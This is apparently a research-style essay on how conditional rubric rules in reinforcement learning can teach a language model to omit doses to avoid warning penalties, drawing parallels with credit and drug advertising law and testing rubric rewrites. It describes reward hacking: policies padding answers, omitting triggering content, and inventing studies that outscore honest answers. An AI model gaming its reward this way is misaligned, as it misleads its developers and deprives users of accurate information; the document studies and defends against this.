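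Advertisements for credit cards and other revolving accounts have their own disclosure triggers. Under *§ 1026.16 Advertising*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's current text and commentary, a negative statement about a cost triggers disclosures just as a positive one does. A card issuer that advertises "no annual membership fee" must state the APR, any membership fee it could charge, and any minimum, fixed or transaction charge that counts as a finance charge. Otherwise it could advertise the absence of one fee and omit the costs it does impose. But "low fees" in an advertisement for a home-equity credit line triggers no disclosures, so a lender can still avoid them by using vague wording.

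Negative statements don't always trigger disclosures. "No closing costs" is a trigger in an advertisement for a home-equity line but not in one for an ordinary mortgage. Implied terms are triggers in both kinds of advertisement. Burns (2021), in *Understanding Regulation Z's Advertising Requirements*, gives the example of "80 percent financing available", which implies a 20 percent down payment.

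### Lenders that stopped advertising their rates

The best evidence of avoidance comes from Thain's *Credit Advertising and the Law* (1976), which reports that after the Act "most creditors simply stopped advertising their interest rates." Rate advertising had apparently recovered a little by 1976 but was still far less common than before the Act. But Congress had intended the disclosures to give consumers more information.

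Thain had run the FTC's division of national advertising from 1970 to 1973, so he was well placed to know, but he gives no counts. His sources are a technical study for the National Commission on Consumer Finance, a statement by a member of Congress and a telephone call with an FTC official.

In a policy statement of October 1969, three months after the Act took effect, the FTC observed that some advertisers had begun using "general credit advertising", and that this avoided the Act's requirements. This official remark from the time is good evidence that avoidance happened, though "some advertisers" is a much weaker claim than Thain's "most creditors".

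The Act also required lenders to state rates annually, which makes the cause of the decline harder to identify. Before 1969, lenders usually quoted monthly or weekly rates. A store that had advertised 1.5 percent a month now had to call it 18 percent a year, and might have preferred to leave the rate out even if stating it triggered no other disclosures. Stating the APR for fixed-period credit triggered none, because the drafters had exempted it to encourage advertisers to use it. Stating a rate for revolving credit triggered a long list. Thain doesn't say how much of the decline came from each kind of credit, so some of it may have had nothing to do with the additional disclosures.

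Some of the lost content was misleading. The Act virtually eliminated offers of expensive goods for "$1 down and $1 per week", which had been fairly common. Readers may be better off seeing no terms than seeing only those.

Other evidence shows only that disclosures were easy to avoid. The FTC manual identifies phrases that don't trigger disclosures, but it doesn't show that any advertiser chose them for that reason. Burns comes closer, describing a recent bank examination in which a lender's website gave an interest rate without the APR and mentioned a repayment period of up to two years without the required disclosures. The examiners attributed the violations to poor oversight, because the lender "had not intended to disclose rates or include triggering terms" on those pages. This shows that the lender planned to leave out triggering terms, but not why.

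Compliance figures don't show how often advertisers avoid disclosures by leaving out the terms that require them. A 1971 FTC survey found 86 percent compliance with the Act, but an advertiser that states no terms also complies with the advertising rules. Similarly, a model can't fail a conditional grading rule if it leaves out the content that triggers it.

### What regulators did about vague credit advertisements

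The FTC first responded by making some vague claims riskier. Its 1969 statement said that a store offering "easy credit" implies, among other things, that it accepts customers whose credit others would reject, that its prices and finance charges are no higher than elsewhere, and that it treats people fairly if they miss a payment. A store that couldn't live up to those claims risked a charge of deceptive advertising. In the dosage calculation, an answer without a dose scored zero, and the FTC was in effect pushing the score for some evasive advertisements below that. Plenty of vague wording remained safe under the Act itself, including "liberal budget terms" and "easy monthly payments".

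Others wanted to shorten the list of duties. In 1976, a department store that advertised the rate on its charge accounts also had to explain:

- any period in which customers could pay without a finance charge
- how it worked out the balance on which it charged interest
- how it worked out the finance charge
- each periodic rate, the balances it applied to and the matching annual rate
- when it could impose other charges, and how it would calculate them
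- the minimum payment

In 1972 the National Commission on Consumer Finance recommended letting stores state the periodic and annual rates with no further disclosure, and shortening the list of disclosures required for other terms. The Act's supporters in Congress reacted unfavorably. Thain thought Congress would eventually shorten the list and might also require every credit advertisement to state a rate. He reasoned that the rules should inform consumers without stopping creditors from advertising.

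The lists are shorter now. Advertisements for fixed-period credit no longer have to state the cash price or the total of all payments, and "no down payment" is no longer a trigger. On revolving accounts, however, "12 percent Annual Percentage Rate" still triggers disclosures, so the Commission's main proposal for those accounts isn't in the current rule. The guidance that sets out the shorter lists does not give the silence Thain described as a reason for the change. The APR exemption in the original Act is the only trigger provision that lawmakers demonstrably shaped to protect useful content.

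### Drug commercials before and after 1997

US law requires advertisements for prescription drugs to include a *brief summary* of side effects, effectiveness and *contraindications* (reasons a patient shouldn't take the drug). NAB, the broadcasters' trade association, says the broadcast version of this requirement applies to advertisements "containing product claims". The requirement doesn't cover a *reminder advertisement*, which names a drug but doesn't say what it is for, or a *help-seeking advertisement*, which describes a condition and suggests seeing a doctor but doesn't name a drug. A company can therefore avoid disclosing the risks by leaving out either the drug's use or its name.

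Despite its name, the brief summary fills several pages for many drugs, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate "Adequate Provision" Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. A magazine can print those pages behind the advertisement, but a 60-second commercial can't fit them in.

Before 1997, most companies responded by staying off the air. Public Citizen's *Citizen Petition to Ban Direct-To-Consumer (DTC) Advertising of Human Prescription Drugs* (2026) calls broadcast drug advertising then "extremely rare" because of the airtime the summary needed. Zywicki (2026), in *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, says that the advertisements mostly ran in magazines. Public Citizen wants to ban these advertisements completely and Zywicki wants to keep them, so their agreement makes this account somewhat more credible. The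 same claims triggered the same duty in magazines and on television, and companies used the medium where the summary was cheap to include.

This evidence shows that advertisers avoided the duty, but mostly by not advertising on television at all. It doesn't show how many of the few commercials that did run named a drug without saying what it treats. Those commercials would be a closer parallel to an answer about ibuprofen that leaves out the dose.

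In 1997 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance that made the duty much easier to meet. Since 1969, the regulations had allowed a commercial to give only the major risks, known as the *major statement*, if the company made "adequate provision" for viewers to get the full information elsewhere. The guidance explained that companies could do this by referring viewers to a toll-free number, a website, a print advertisement and their doctor or pharmacist. Commercials that made claims about a drug still had to describe its major risks.

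Public Citizen says that broadcast advertising then "expanded rapidly". By 2025, drug companies were spending $6.9 billion a year on television, according to the Video Advertising Bureau, which represents television companies. Rijo (2026), in *Pharma TV ad spend drops 4% in 2025 as digital gains 21%*, reports that figure along with $18.7 billion for digital advertising. The 2025 television total can't show how much of the growth came from the guidance, because new drugs and higher advertising prices would also have raised it over those 28 years. The timing, the earlier rarity of commercials and the agreement between the two sides are better evidence that the cost of disclosure had been limiting television advertising.

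### The plan to undo the 1997 change

In September 2025, President Trump told health officials to increase the risk information in drug advertising. The same day, the FDA announced more enforcement letters and a plan to abolish the adequate-provision alternative. Commercials that make claims about a drug would then have to contain the full brief summary.

The FDA listed the rule in its 2026 agenda and aimed to publish a proposal in December 2026. The agency would then take comments, typically for 60 to 90 days, before it could finalize the rule. In mid-November, Zywicki said the rule was "still in the early stages".

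Nearly everyone expects the rule to drive most drug commercials off the air. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) and Latham & Watkins say it could amount to a ban because it would make commercials too long to afford. The specialists quoted in *Experts*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, agree. Lawyers for drug companies have a reason to predict this, but according to Zywicki, the FDA also expects "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". The agency expects annual costs above $100 million as well.

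The dispute is mainly about whether losing the commercials would be bad. The health department calls adequate provision a loophole that lets companies withhold safety information. Levy and Wasserstein reply that commercials already state the key risks. They also point out that the FDA had earlier advised companies to focus on the most important risks in print advertisements instead of listing them all. Public Citizen believes the advertising does harm, so it would welcome the loss of the commercials, but it objects that the planned rule might not bring that about. A developer with a dosage rule usually wants the dose in the answer and so, unlike Public Citizen, would mind if the rule led the model to leave it out.

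Stricter enforcement alone hasn't yet had a clear effect on drug advertising spending. Rijo reports that the FDA sent drug companies 296 letters about promotional material between September 9, 2025 and September 30, 2026. Of these, 52 named television advertisements, and 98 percent of the 212 formal warning letters concerned digital platforms. An industry group reported that television spending fell 4 percent in 2025 while digital spending rose 21 percent, but most of that year came before the crackdown. The same group had reported in May 2026 that television spending rose 53 percent after the crackdown, and Rijo found that some figures in the two reports don't match.

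Prescription drug commercials have also grown longer. Those of 45 seconds or more made up 80 percent of the total in the second quarter of 2026, up from 68 percent two years earlier. The industry group connects this to regulatory pressure, but most of the change came before September 2025. Another possible cause is an FDA rule from late 2023 that set stricter standards for the major statement, including a requirement to present it in both speech and text. In *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements*, the FDA counted airtime shifted from other content to the risks as an ongoing cost to companies. Warnings similarly take up room in an answer with a length limit. Companies could make room for the risks without dropping claims by buying longer commercials, but the figures don't test that explanation.

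### Which part of the incentive each change moved

In the payoff formula for the dosage rule, an author can change the cost of the obligation or the value of the content. A separate choice is how much content counts as a trigger. Most of the legal changes moved the cost:

| Change | Lever | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Lending Act, 1969 | Higher cost of stating terms, and less attractive rates | Most creditors stopped advertising rates, according to Thain |
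| APR exemption for fixed-period credit, in the same Act | Narrower trigger | Rate advertising was still uncommon in 1976 |
| FTC statement on "easy credit", 1969 | Lower value of a vague alternative | Effect unknown |
| Shorter credit disclosures, after 1976 | Lower cost | Effect unknown |
| "No down payment" no longer a trigger, after 1976 | Narrower trigger | Effect unknown |
| FDA guidance, 1997 | Lower cost | Television advertising expanded rapidly |
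| Planned end of adequate provision | Higher cost | FDA expects less advertising or none |

The 1997 guidance is the clearest case, because the trigger stayed the same and companies had as much reason as before to advertise their drugs on television. The APR exemption suggests that narrowing a trigger has a limited effect. Lenders could state a rate without taking on further duties, but a lender with an 18 percent rate still had little reason to advertise it. A dealer with low-rate financing from the manufacturer does have a reason, and the FTC manual uses such a dealer as its example of advertising an APR alone.

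None of the changes made the content itself more valuable. Some of the Act's critics wanted every credit advertisement to include a rate, which would have come closest because an advertiser would have lost something by leaving the rate out. That requirement resembles giving the dose its own criterion with adequate weight.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Advertisers can plan for a new rule by working out what it will cost and changing their advertisements before anyone penalizes them, as lenders apparently did in 1969. A policy has no commercial motive and only follows its reward. The history of advertising therefore shows the direction of the incentive, but it gives little evidence of how quickly a policy would follow it or whether the policy would get stuck leaving content out.

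A drug company can also avoid a rule on broadcast ads by buying magazine pages instead of airtime, or by not advertising. A policy doesn't have these options because it has to produce some answer to every prompt, even if only a refusal.

Lenders also avoid the obligation for a different reason. A policy may leave out a dose because its warnings often fail grading. A careful lender can copy the required wording and be fairly sure of passing, although examiners still find mistakes. Penalties were also limited in the Act's early years. Knowing violators risked a $5,000 fine or a year in prison, but the FTC usually just ordered violators to stop, and until 1975 only the company named in an order faced a civil penalty for breaking it. Lenders probably left out terms less from fear of failing the obligation than because disclosures were costly and an annual rate looked unattractive. The advertising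 cases are therefore better evidence about burdensome obligations than about ones that are hard to meet reliably.

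## Ways to rewrite a conditional rule

An author who suspects that the dosage rule rewards omission can change its wording, its weight or the way the judge scores it. Careful drafting alone won't help. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a criterion measures one behavior, has consistent conditions, can be assessed by a judge from the prompt and the answer, describes high and low scores concretely, and has a clear scope. "If the answer gives dosages, it must include warnings" is weak on the last two, because it doesn't say what counts as a warning or whether "two tablets" is a dosage. If an author fixed both, a model could still avoid the rule by leaving the dose out, because none of the five properties concerns who controls the condition.

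The table compares average scores under the original rule and five rewrites, using invented values. The user needs a dose. A response loses 12 points for breaking the rule and 1 point for including a warning, and warnings pass 90% of the time.

| Rule | No dose | Dose with attempted warnings | Dose alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −2.2 | −12 |
| Condition on the request | −12 | −2.2 | −12 |
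| Original, plus 3 points for the dose | 0 | 0.8 | −9 |
| One joint item worth 12 | 0 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Joint item that also accepts an explanation | 11.3, if explained | 9.8 | 0 |
| Original, with warnings free to include | 0 | −1.2 | −12 |

### Tie the rule to the request

The new wording is "If the user needs a dose, the answer must state it with warnings." An answer that leaves the dose out now loses the full 12 points, so attempting both the dose and the warnings scores 9.8 points more. The model can't avoid the condition by changing its answer, because whether the condition applies depends only on the prompt.

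Roy and colleagues include a condition of this kind, which they call an *applicability gate*, in their fixed set of repairs for faulty criteria. Their example gives a score of 0 if the prompt doesn't request code, and otherwise checks that the answer provides complete code. Every answer to a prompt that doesn't ask for code gets the same zero, which GRPO cancels. They allow one gate per criterion and no nested conditions in its main definition. But another of their repairs caps a factual accuracy score at 2 out of 5 if the answer contains any verifiably false claim, and a model can avoid that cap by making fewer claims.

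It can be hard to decide who "needs" a dose. If the judge decides this for each answer, the answer can influence the verdict, for example by telling the user that no particular dose is necessary. It is safer to decide once per prompt, while writing the rubric. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, effectively forces the rubric writer to do this, because its judge sees only the answer and one criterion, without the prompt. The judge could not check a condition about the user, so the rubric for the ibuprofen question must require the dose unconditionally.

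Mistakes at that stage cause over-triggering. If the author wrongly marks a question about what ibuprofen is for as needing a dose, the same 9.8-point gap pushes the policy to add one. Such mistakes may be fairly common, judging by the mislabelled requests in OpenAI's work on rule-based rewards. The rule also does harm when the user needs a dose but the model can't safely give one. When the parent doesn't mention the baby's weight, for example, the rule penalizes asking for it as heavily as ignoring the question.

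### Pay for the dose separately

An author can keep the original rule and add a separately weighted criterion, "States the usual adult dose". In the example, that weight must exceed 2.2 points for the dose to be worth giving, so 3 is enough. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. If the warnings rule is critical on that scale and the other values stay the same, the threshold falls to 1.5 points, so the dose criterion would have to be at least major.

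Gunjal and colleagues' bicarbonate rubric combines separate credit with a narrow trigger. Its deduction for ignoring the risks of overcorrection seems to apply only if the answer recommends the full calculated amount, 780 milliequivalents, instead of the safer 150. If so, the deduction doesn't apply to a model that recommends 150, and the model has no need to leave content out to avoid it.

The problem with separate credit is that one weight has to cover drugs with very different warnings. Suppose the policy's warnings for a drug with complicated interactions pass only 30% of the time. The dose must then be worth more than 9.4 points for the policy to include it. If an author sets it at 10, the rule will reward the policy for giving a dangerous dose, even though 70% of those answers will have inadequate warnings.

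There is also some evidence that adjusting weights achieves little by itself. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical medical criteria, removed the weight of duplicates and formatting, and deducted points for needless tests. The trained model scored 25.3 on physicians' criteria it hadn't trained on, compared with 26.0 before the change. Gunjal and colleagues' model scored slightly higher on HealthBench without importance labels in its training rubrics (38.8%) than with them (37.2%). But neither experiment counted omissions, and a weight matters most when it changes which answer scores best, as it does here.

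### Make the dose and warnings one item

The third rewrite is "Gives the usual adult dose and the main warnings for that drug", worth 12 points if the answer does both and nothing otherwise. On a prompt that calls for a dose, this has exactly the same effect under GRPO as the request-based rule, because all three payoffs are 12 points higher. With separate credit of 3 points for the dose and a 12-point penalty if the warnings fail, giving the dose raises the expected score only if the warnings pass more than 83% of the time. The joint item lowers that threshold to 8%, because a failed attempt loses only the points that including the warnings takes away.

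That low bar is also a weakness, because a dose without warnings now scores the same as no dose, so a policy with poor warnings gains nothing by leaving the dose out. The policy may also learn slowly, because a half-right answer scores nothing. Suppose it gives a dose half the time and its warnings pass 10% of the time. Only 5% of answers succeed, and about 66% of groups of eight contain no success. The joint item gives the policy no useful guidance on those groups.

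Most advice on rubrics is against joint items. Roy and colleagues want each criterion to measure a single behavior, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, want criteria that an answer can fail one at a time. Tkachenko and colleagues agree but allow an exception when neither part has any value without the other, as with a longitude and a latitude. It is reasonable to consider a chemotherapy dose similarly worthless without its warnings, but that is harder to justify for ibuprofen.

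### ProRubric and its failure clauses

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests joint items on a larger scale, with a method called ProRubric. A language model sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a task. In medicine, these are ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends with a *failure clause*, a fault that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. The judge gives one yes-or-no verdict per group. The reward is

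$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} m_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. One failure makes the whole product zero.

An answer with no dose still avoids the penalty for "gives dosages without warnings", so grouping criteria discourages omission only if another criterion in the same group requires the dose.

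Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the usual weighted sum with three alternatives: the original criteria placed in groups, ProRubric, and a single overall score.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
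| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Partly satisfy a criterion | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for inserting a name, and ProRubric heavily penalized the needless test, but neither did much about omission. Paraphrasing raised every reward by about a point, so a paraphrase is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by 2.0 points under the weighted sum, 1.9 after grouping and 3.2 with ProRubric.

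If the criteria pass independently, including a required item raises the expected score by the group's total weight times the chance that everything else in the group passes. Suppose a group has seven criteria worth 2 points each, and each of the other six passes 70% of the time. Including the dose then adds $14 \times 0.7^6$, or about 1.6 points, which is less than the 2 it would add if graded alone. If the group contains only the dose and its warnings, and the warnings pass 90% of the time, including the dose adds $4 \times 0.9$, or 3.6 points. An author who wants the model to include the dose should therefore keep the group small.

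The researchers then trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, and *appropriateness*, the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One of the appropriateness criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Results for the smaller model are averages over three runs, except for its untrained version.

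| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

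When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. The ProRubric model wrote 5,300 characters and met both. Across all prompts, ProRubric regained 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost. For the larger model, the score was 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. Halving the limit on answer length had almost no effect, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

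After training with ProRubric, the model still scored well below its starting point on appropriateness. Credit from different groups still adds up, so padding still raises the reward. Two judges that saw no rubric disagreed about whether training had helped. When they had a preference, one favored the ProRubric model over the untrained one about two-thirds of the time, and the other favored the untrained model 80% of the time. The failure clauses added only 2.3 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. With a single group, all eight answers received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so those sets gave training no guidance. A joint item can cause the same problem.

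### Accept an explanation instead

A rule that always requires a dose can teach a policy to make one up. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a rubric that required answers to name studies and report how many patients each had and how many relapsed, although nobody had run trials on the question. An answer with invented studies scored 0.69, while an honest answer that said there were no trials scored 0.14.

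That example comes from an analysis of 12,147 cases in which a rubric gave one answer its highest score and another a much lower score, but a judge without the rubric preferred the lower-scoring answer. Rewards for fabricated evidence accounted for 10% of the cases in medical training, 2% in law and finance, and none in a mixture of science and business tasks. The analysis recommends that rubrics reward answers for reporting that evidence is absent.

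Tkachenko and colleagues say a criterion may demand specific content, such as a number or a citation, only if the answer is in the prompt, follows from it or is common knowledge. Otherwise the rubric writer should drop the criterion or phrase it "disjunctively so the correct behaviour passes." A dosage criterion then becomes "States the dose with warnings, or explains why it can't and what to do." A rubric can demand the usual adult dose of ibuprofen because it is common knowledge, but a baby's dose depends on weight, so if the parent hasn't given the weight, the criterion should also accept an explanation.

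If the alternative is available on every prompt, the policy will always use it. An explanation of why the model can't give a dose is easy to write and suits almost any drug. In the table, it passes 98% of the time and loses half a point, so it averages 11.3 points, while a dose with warnings averages 9.8. The rule's author could lower the reward for an explanation to 8 points. It would then average 7.3, and a policy whose warnings pass more than about 70% of the time would do better by giving the dose. Tighter wording would also help, because "asks for the baby's weight" is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase than "explains why it can't".

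Another part of Rubricon flags criteria that reward "I don't know" over a reasonable assumption and a useful answer. It might therefore remove necessary alternatives as well as badly placed ones. Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's scores agreed with expert-rubric scores 9% better than the best competing method's did. They didn't test the disjunctive wording separately, so the support for it comes from the argument and from failures like the invented studies.

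### Make the warnings cheaper

An author can exempt warnings from any length penalty. Without credit for the dose, omitting it still scores 1.2 points higher in the example, because some warnings fail. But the exemption reduces the credit needed for the dose from 2.2 points to 1.2.

How much an exemption saves depends on the penalty. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of tasks written by physicians, adjusts its scores by

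$$s = r - 0.0147 \times \frac{\ell - 2000}{500}$$

where $r$ is the rubric score and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. Dai and colleagues used this in training but applied the penalty only beyond 2,000 characters. At most, 300 characters of warnings would then cost 0.009, or less than 0.2 points on a 20-point rubric. Exempting them would hardly matter. It would matter more under a reward like Ryu and colleagues', which penalizes unnecessary sentences.

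Exempting warnings from the length penalty creates a new risk, since a policy could label background facts as warnings to earn credit for them without the penalty. The judge would then have to decide sentence by sentence which text is really a warning. Capping the exemption at, say, 300 characters would limit the problem.

Simplifying what the rule requires may help more. If it required only the two most serious risks and a pointer to the label, warnings might pass 98% of the time instead of 90%. The average penalty would then fall from 1.2 points to 0.24, nearly the same reduction as not penalizing warnings at all. The FDA's 1997 guidance similarly eased the requirement for television commercials. However, readers affected by the third most serious risk would not see it in the warning.

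### Ask for an overall judgment

The most radical rewrite drops the rule and asks the judge how well the answer serves the user. A milder one keeps the rubric but asks for a single overall rating instead of adding up a score for each criterion. Gunjal and colleagues tried this and call it *implicit aggregation*. Because the judge doesn't score each criterion separately, it can treat a missing dose as a serious fault instead of skipping the criterion about it.

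On appropriateness, this approach did as well as ProRubric for the smaller medical model and slightly better for the larger one (47.6 against 45.8), without rewriting the criteria. It did less well in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss on a similar measure, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. The researchers think detailed scientific criteria overload a judge that has to weigh them all at once.

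However, an overall rating doesn't reliably detect missing content. In the 300-case test, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points compared with a paraphrase, about the same as under the weighted sum. The researchers also tried adding one general criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The judge marked it as failed for 54.0% of the original answers and 57.1% of those without their key sentence. Inserting extra terms from the rubric raised the figure to 81.7%. That judge was much better at noticing clutter than missing content, which it would need to notice to catch trigger avoidance.

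Two AI companies have nevertheless moved toward judgment in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models uses the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. Anthropic warns that a model trained to follow this rule even when it doesn't serve the person may learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. Anthropic presents this as a risk, not a measured result, but a rule that requires warnings after every dose could have the same effect.

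OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five broad values, dropping much of the detailed advice on style but keeping firm boundaries. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that instructions can't cover every case and that capable models need judgment for the rest. A company could write its principles this way and still train on itemized rubrics, since neither document is a grading formula.

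The main objection is that broad judgments are hard to audit. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Gunjal and colleagues also consider explicit weights easier to interpret. If an answer without a dose gets 7 out of 10, the score doesn't show whether the judge noticed the omission. Roy and colleagues note that a judge told to look for a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer may reward a fluent one that promises a 60-day return window when the shop's policy is 30 days.

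Precise criteria can also be exploited. Roy and colleagues had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. This worked 46% of the time against their own fairly specific criteria and 33% of the time against a broader set. Perhaps a specific criterion gives an attacker a clearer target. Their repairs reduced the 46% to 36%. A developer could reasonably train on an overall rating and have a judge separately record whether each answer gave the dose.

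### Delete the dose and grade again

An author can test any of these rewrites before training by taking answers that give a dose with warnings, deleting the dose and the warnings, and grading the answers again with the judge and length penalty that training will use. If the score rises, the rule rewards omission. The test needs a paraphrased version as a control, because even harmless rewording moved scores by a point in the 300-case test. It measures the total score, unlike Fan and Yoon's deletion test, which measured one criterion at a time.

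The test should also use a random sample of the policy's own answers with doses, including those with bad warnings, because good answers alone would miss the most common version of the problem. If the dose earns 2 points and the other values stay the same, an answer with adequate warnings scores 1, and deleting the dose lowers that to 0, so the rule looks safe. But the policy's answers with doses average −0.2 because some have inadequate warnings, so the policy raises its average score by leaving the dose out.

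### Let another model attack the rubric

A second kind of check uses a language model to look for loopholes. Rubricon asks the model to write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion, and suggests using omissions and evasiveness. A reviewer that hasn't seen the rubric then lists what the answer lacks, and another step turns those gaps into criteria. Rubricon also flags prohibitions, because an answer that says nothing passes them. But it exempts necessary safety prohibitions, and "does not give dosages without warnings" could easily count as one.

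Yang and colleagues repeat the attack and repair for up to seven rounds. Their rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. But an attack counts only if the bad answer gets full marks. An answer that omits the dose can't get full marks once the dose has its own criterion, so this check would miss a rule under which leaving out the dose still earns the highest average score.

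Dai and colleagues avoid that limitation by comparing the attack with an honest answer, which must score at least 0.20 higher. If it doesn't, the model rewrites the rubric up to twice. The rewrites they adopted reduced the attack's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01. Adding the attacker to their system raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Professional from 0.506 to 0.533. But after the first repair during training, the attacker found a new loophole in 247 of 293 cases.

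Their analysis also gives some evidence that omission is an uncommon exploit. Only about 1% of the 12,147 cases involved a correct but minimal answer that beat a fuller one, and the researchers note that their policies' exploits "add content and seldom withhold it." But the auditing model used that category only when no other fitted, and it didn't count conditional rules separately, so an author with one unusual rule among many should still test it directly.

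### Count doses during training

Checks before training cannot predict how the policy's warnings will change, so the developer also needs to track the trigger rate on prompts chosen in advance, using a judge that does not affect the reward.

The count needs to begin early in training. In the ProRubric experiments, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, and in Che and colleagues' experiment a model stopped answering easy questions within ten steps. A developer who tests only every 50 steps could find that doses have already disappeared from the model's answers.

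A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a large change. With 200 prompts, one answer to each and a starting rate of 90%, a drop of about 6 percentage points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting smaller drops takes more prompts or several answers to each. Reporting drugs with simple and complicated warnings separately also helps, because an average can hide a drop in the complicated ones. If the rate starts to fall, the developer can stop the run and raise the credit for giving the dose while the policy still does so often enough to learn from it.
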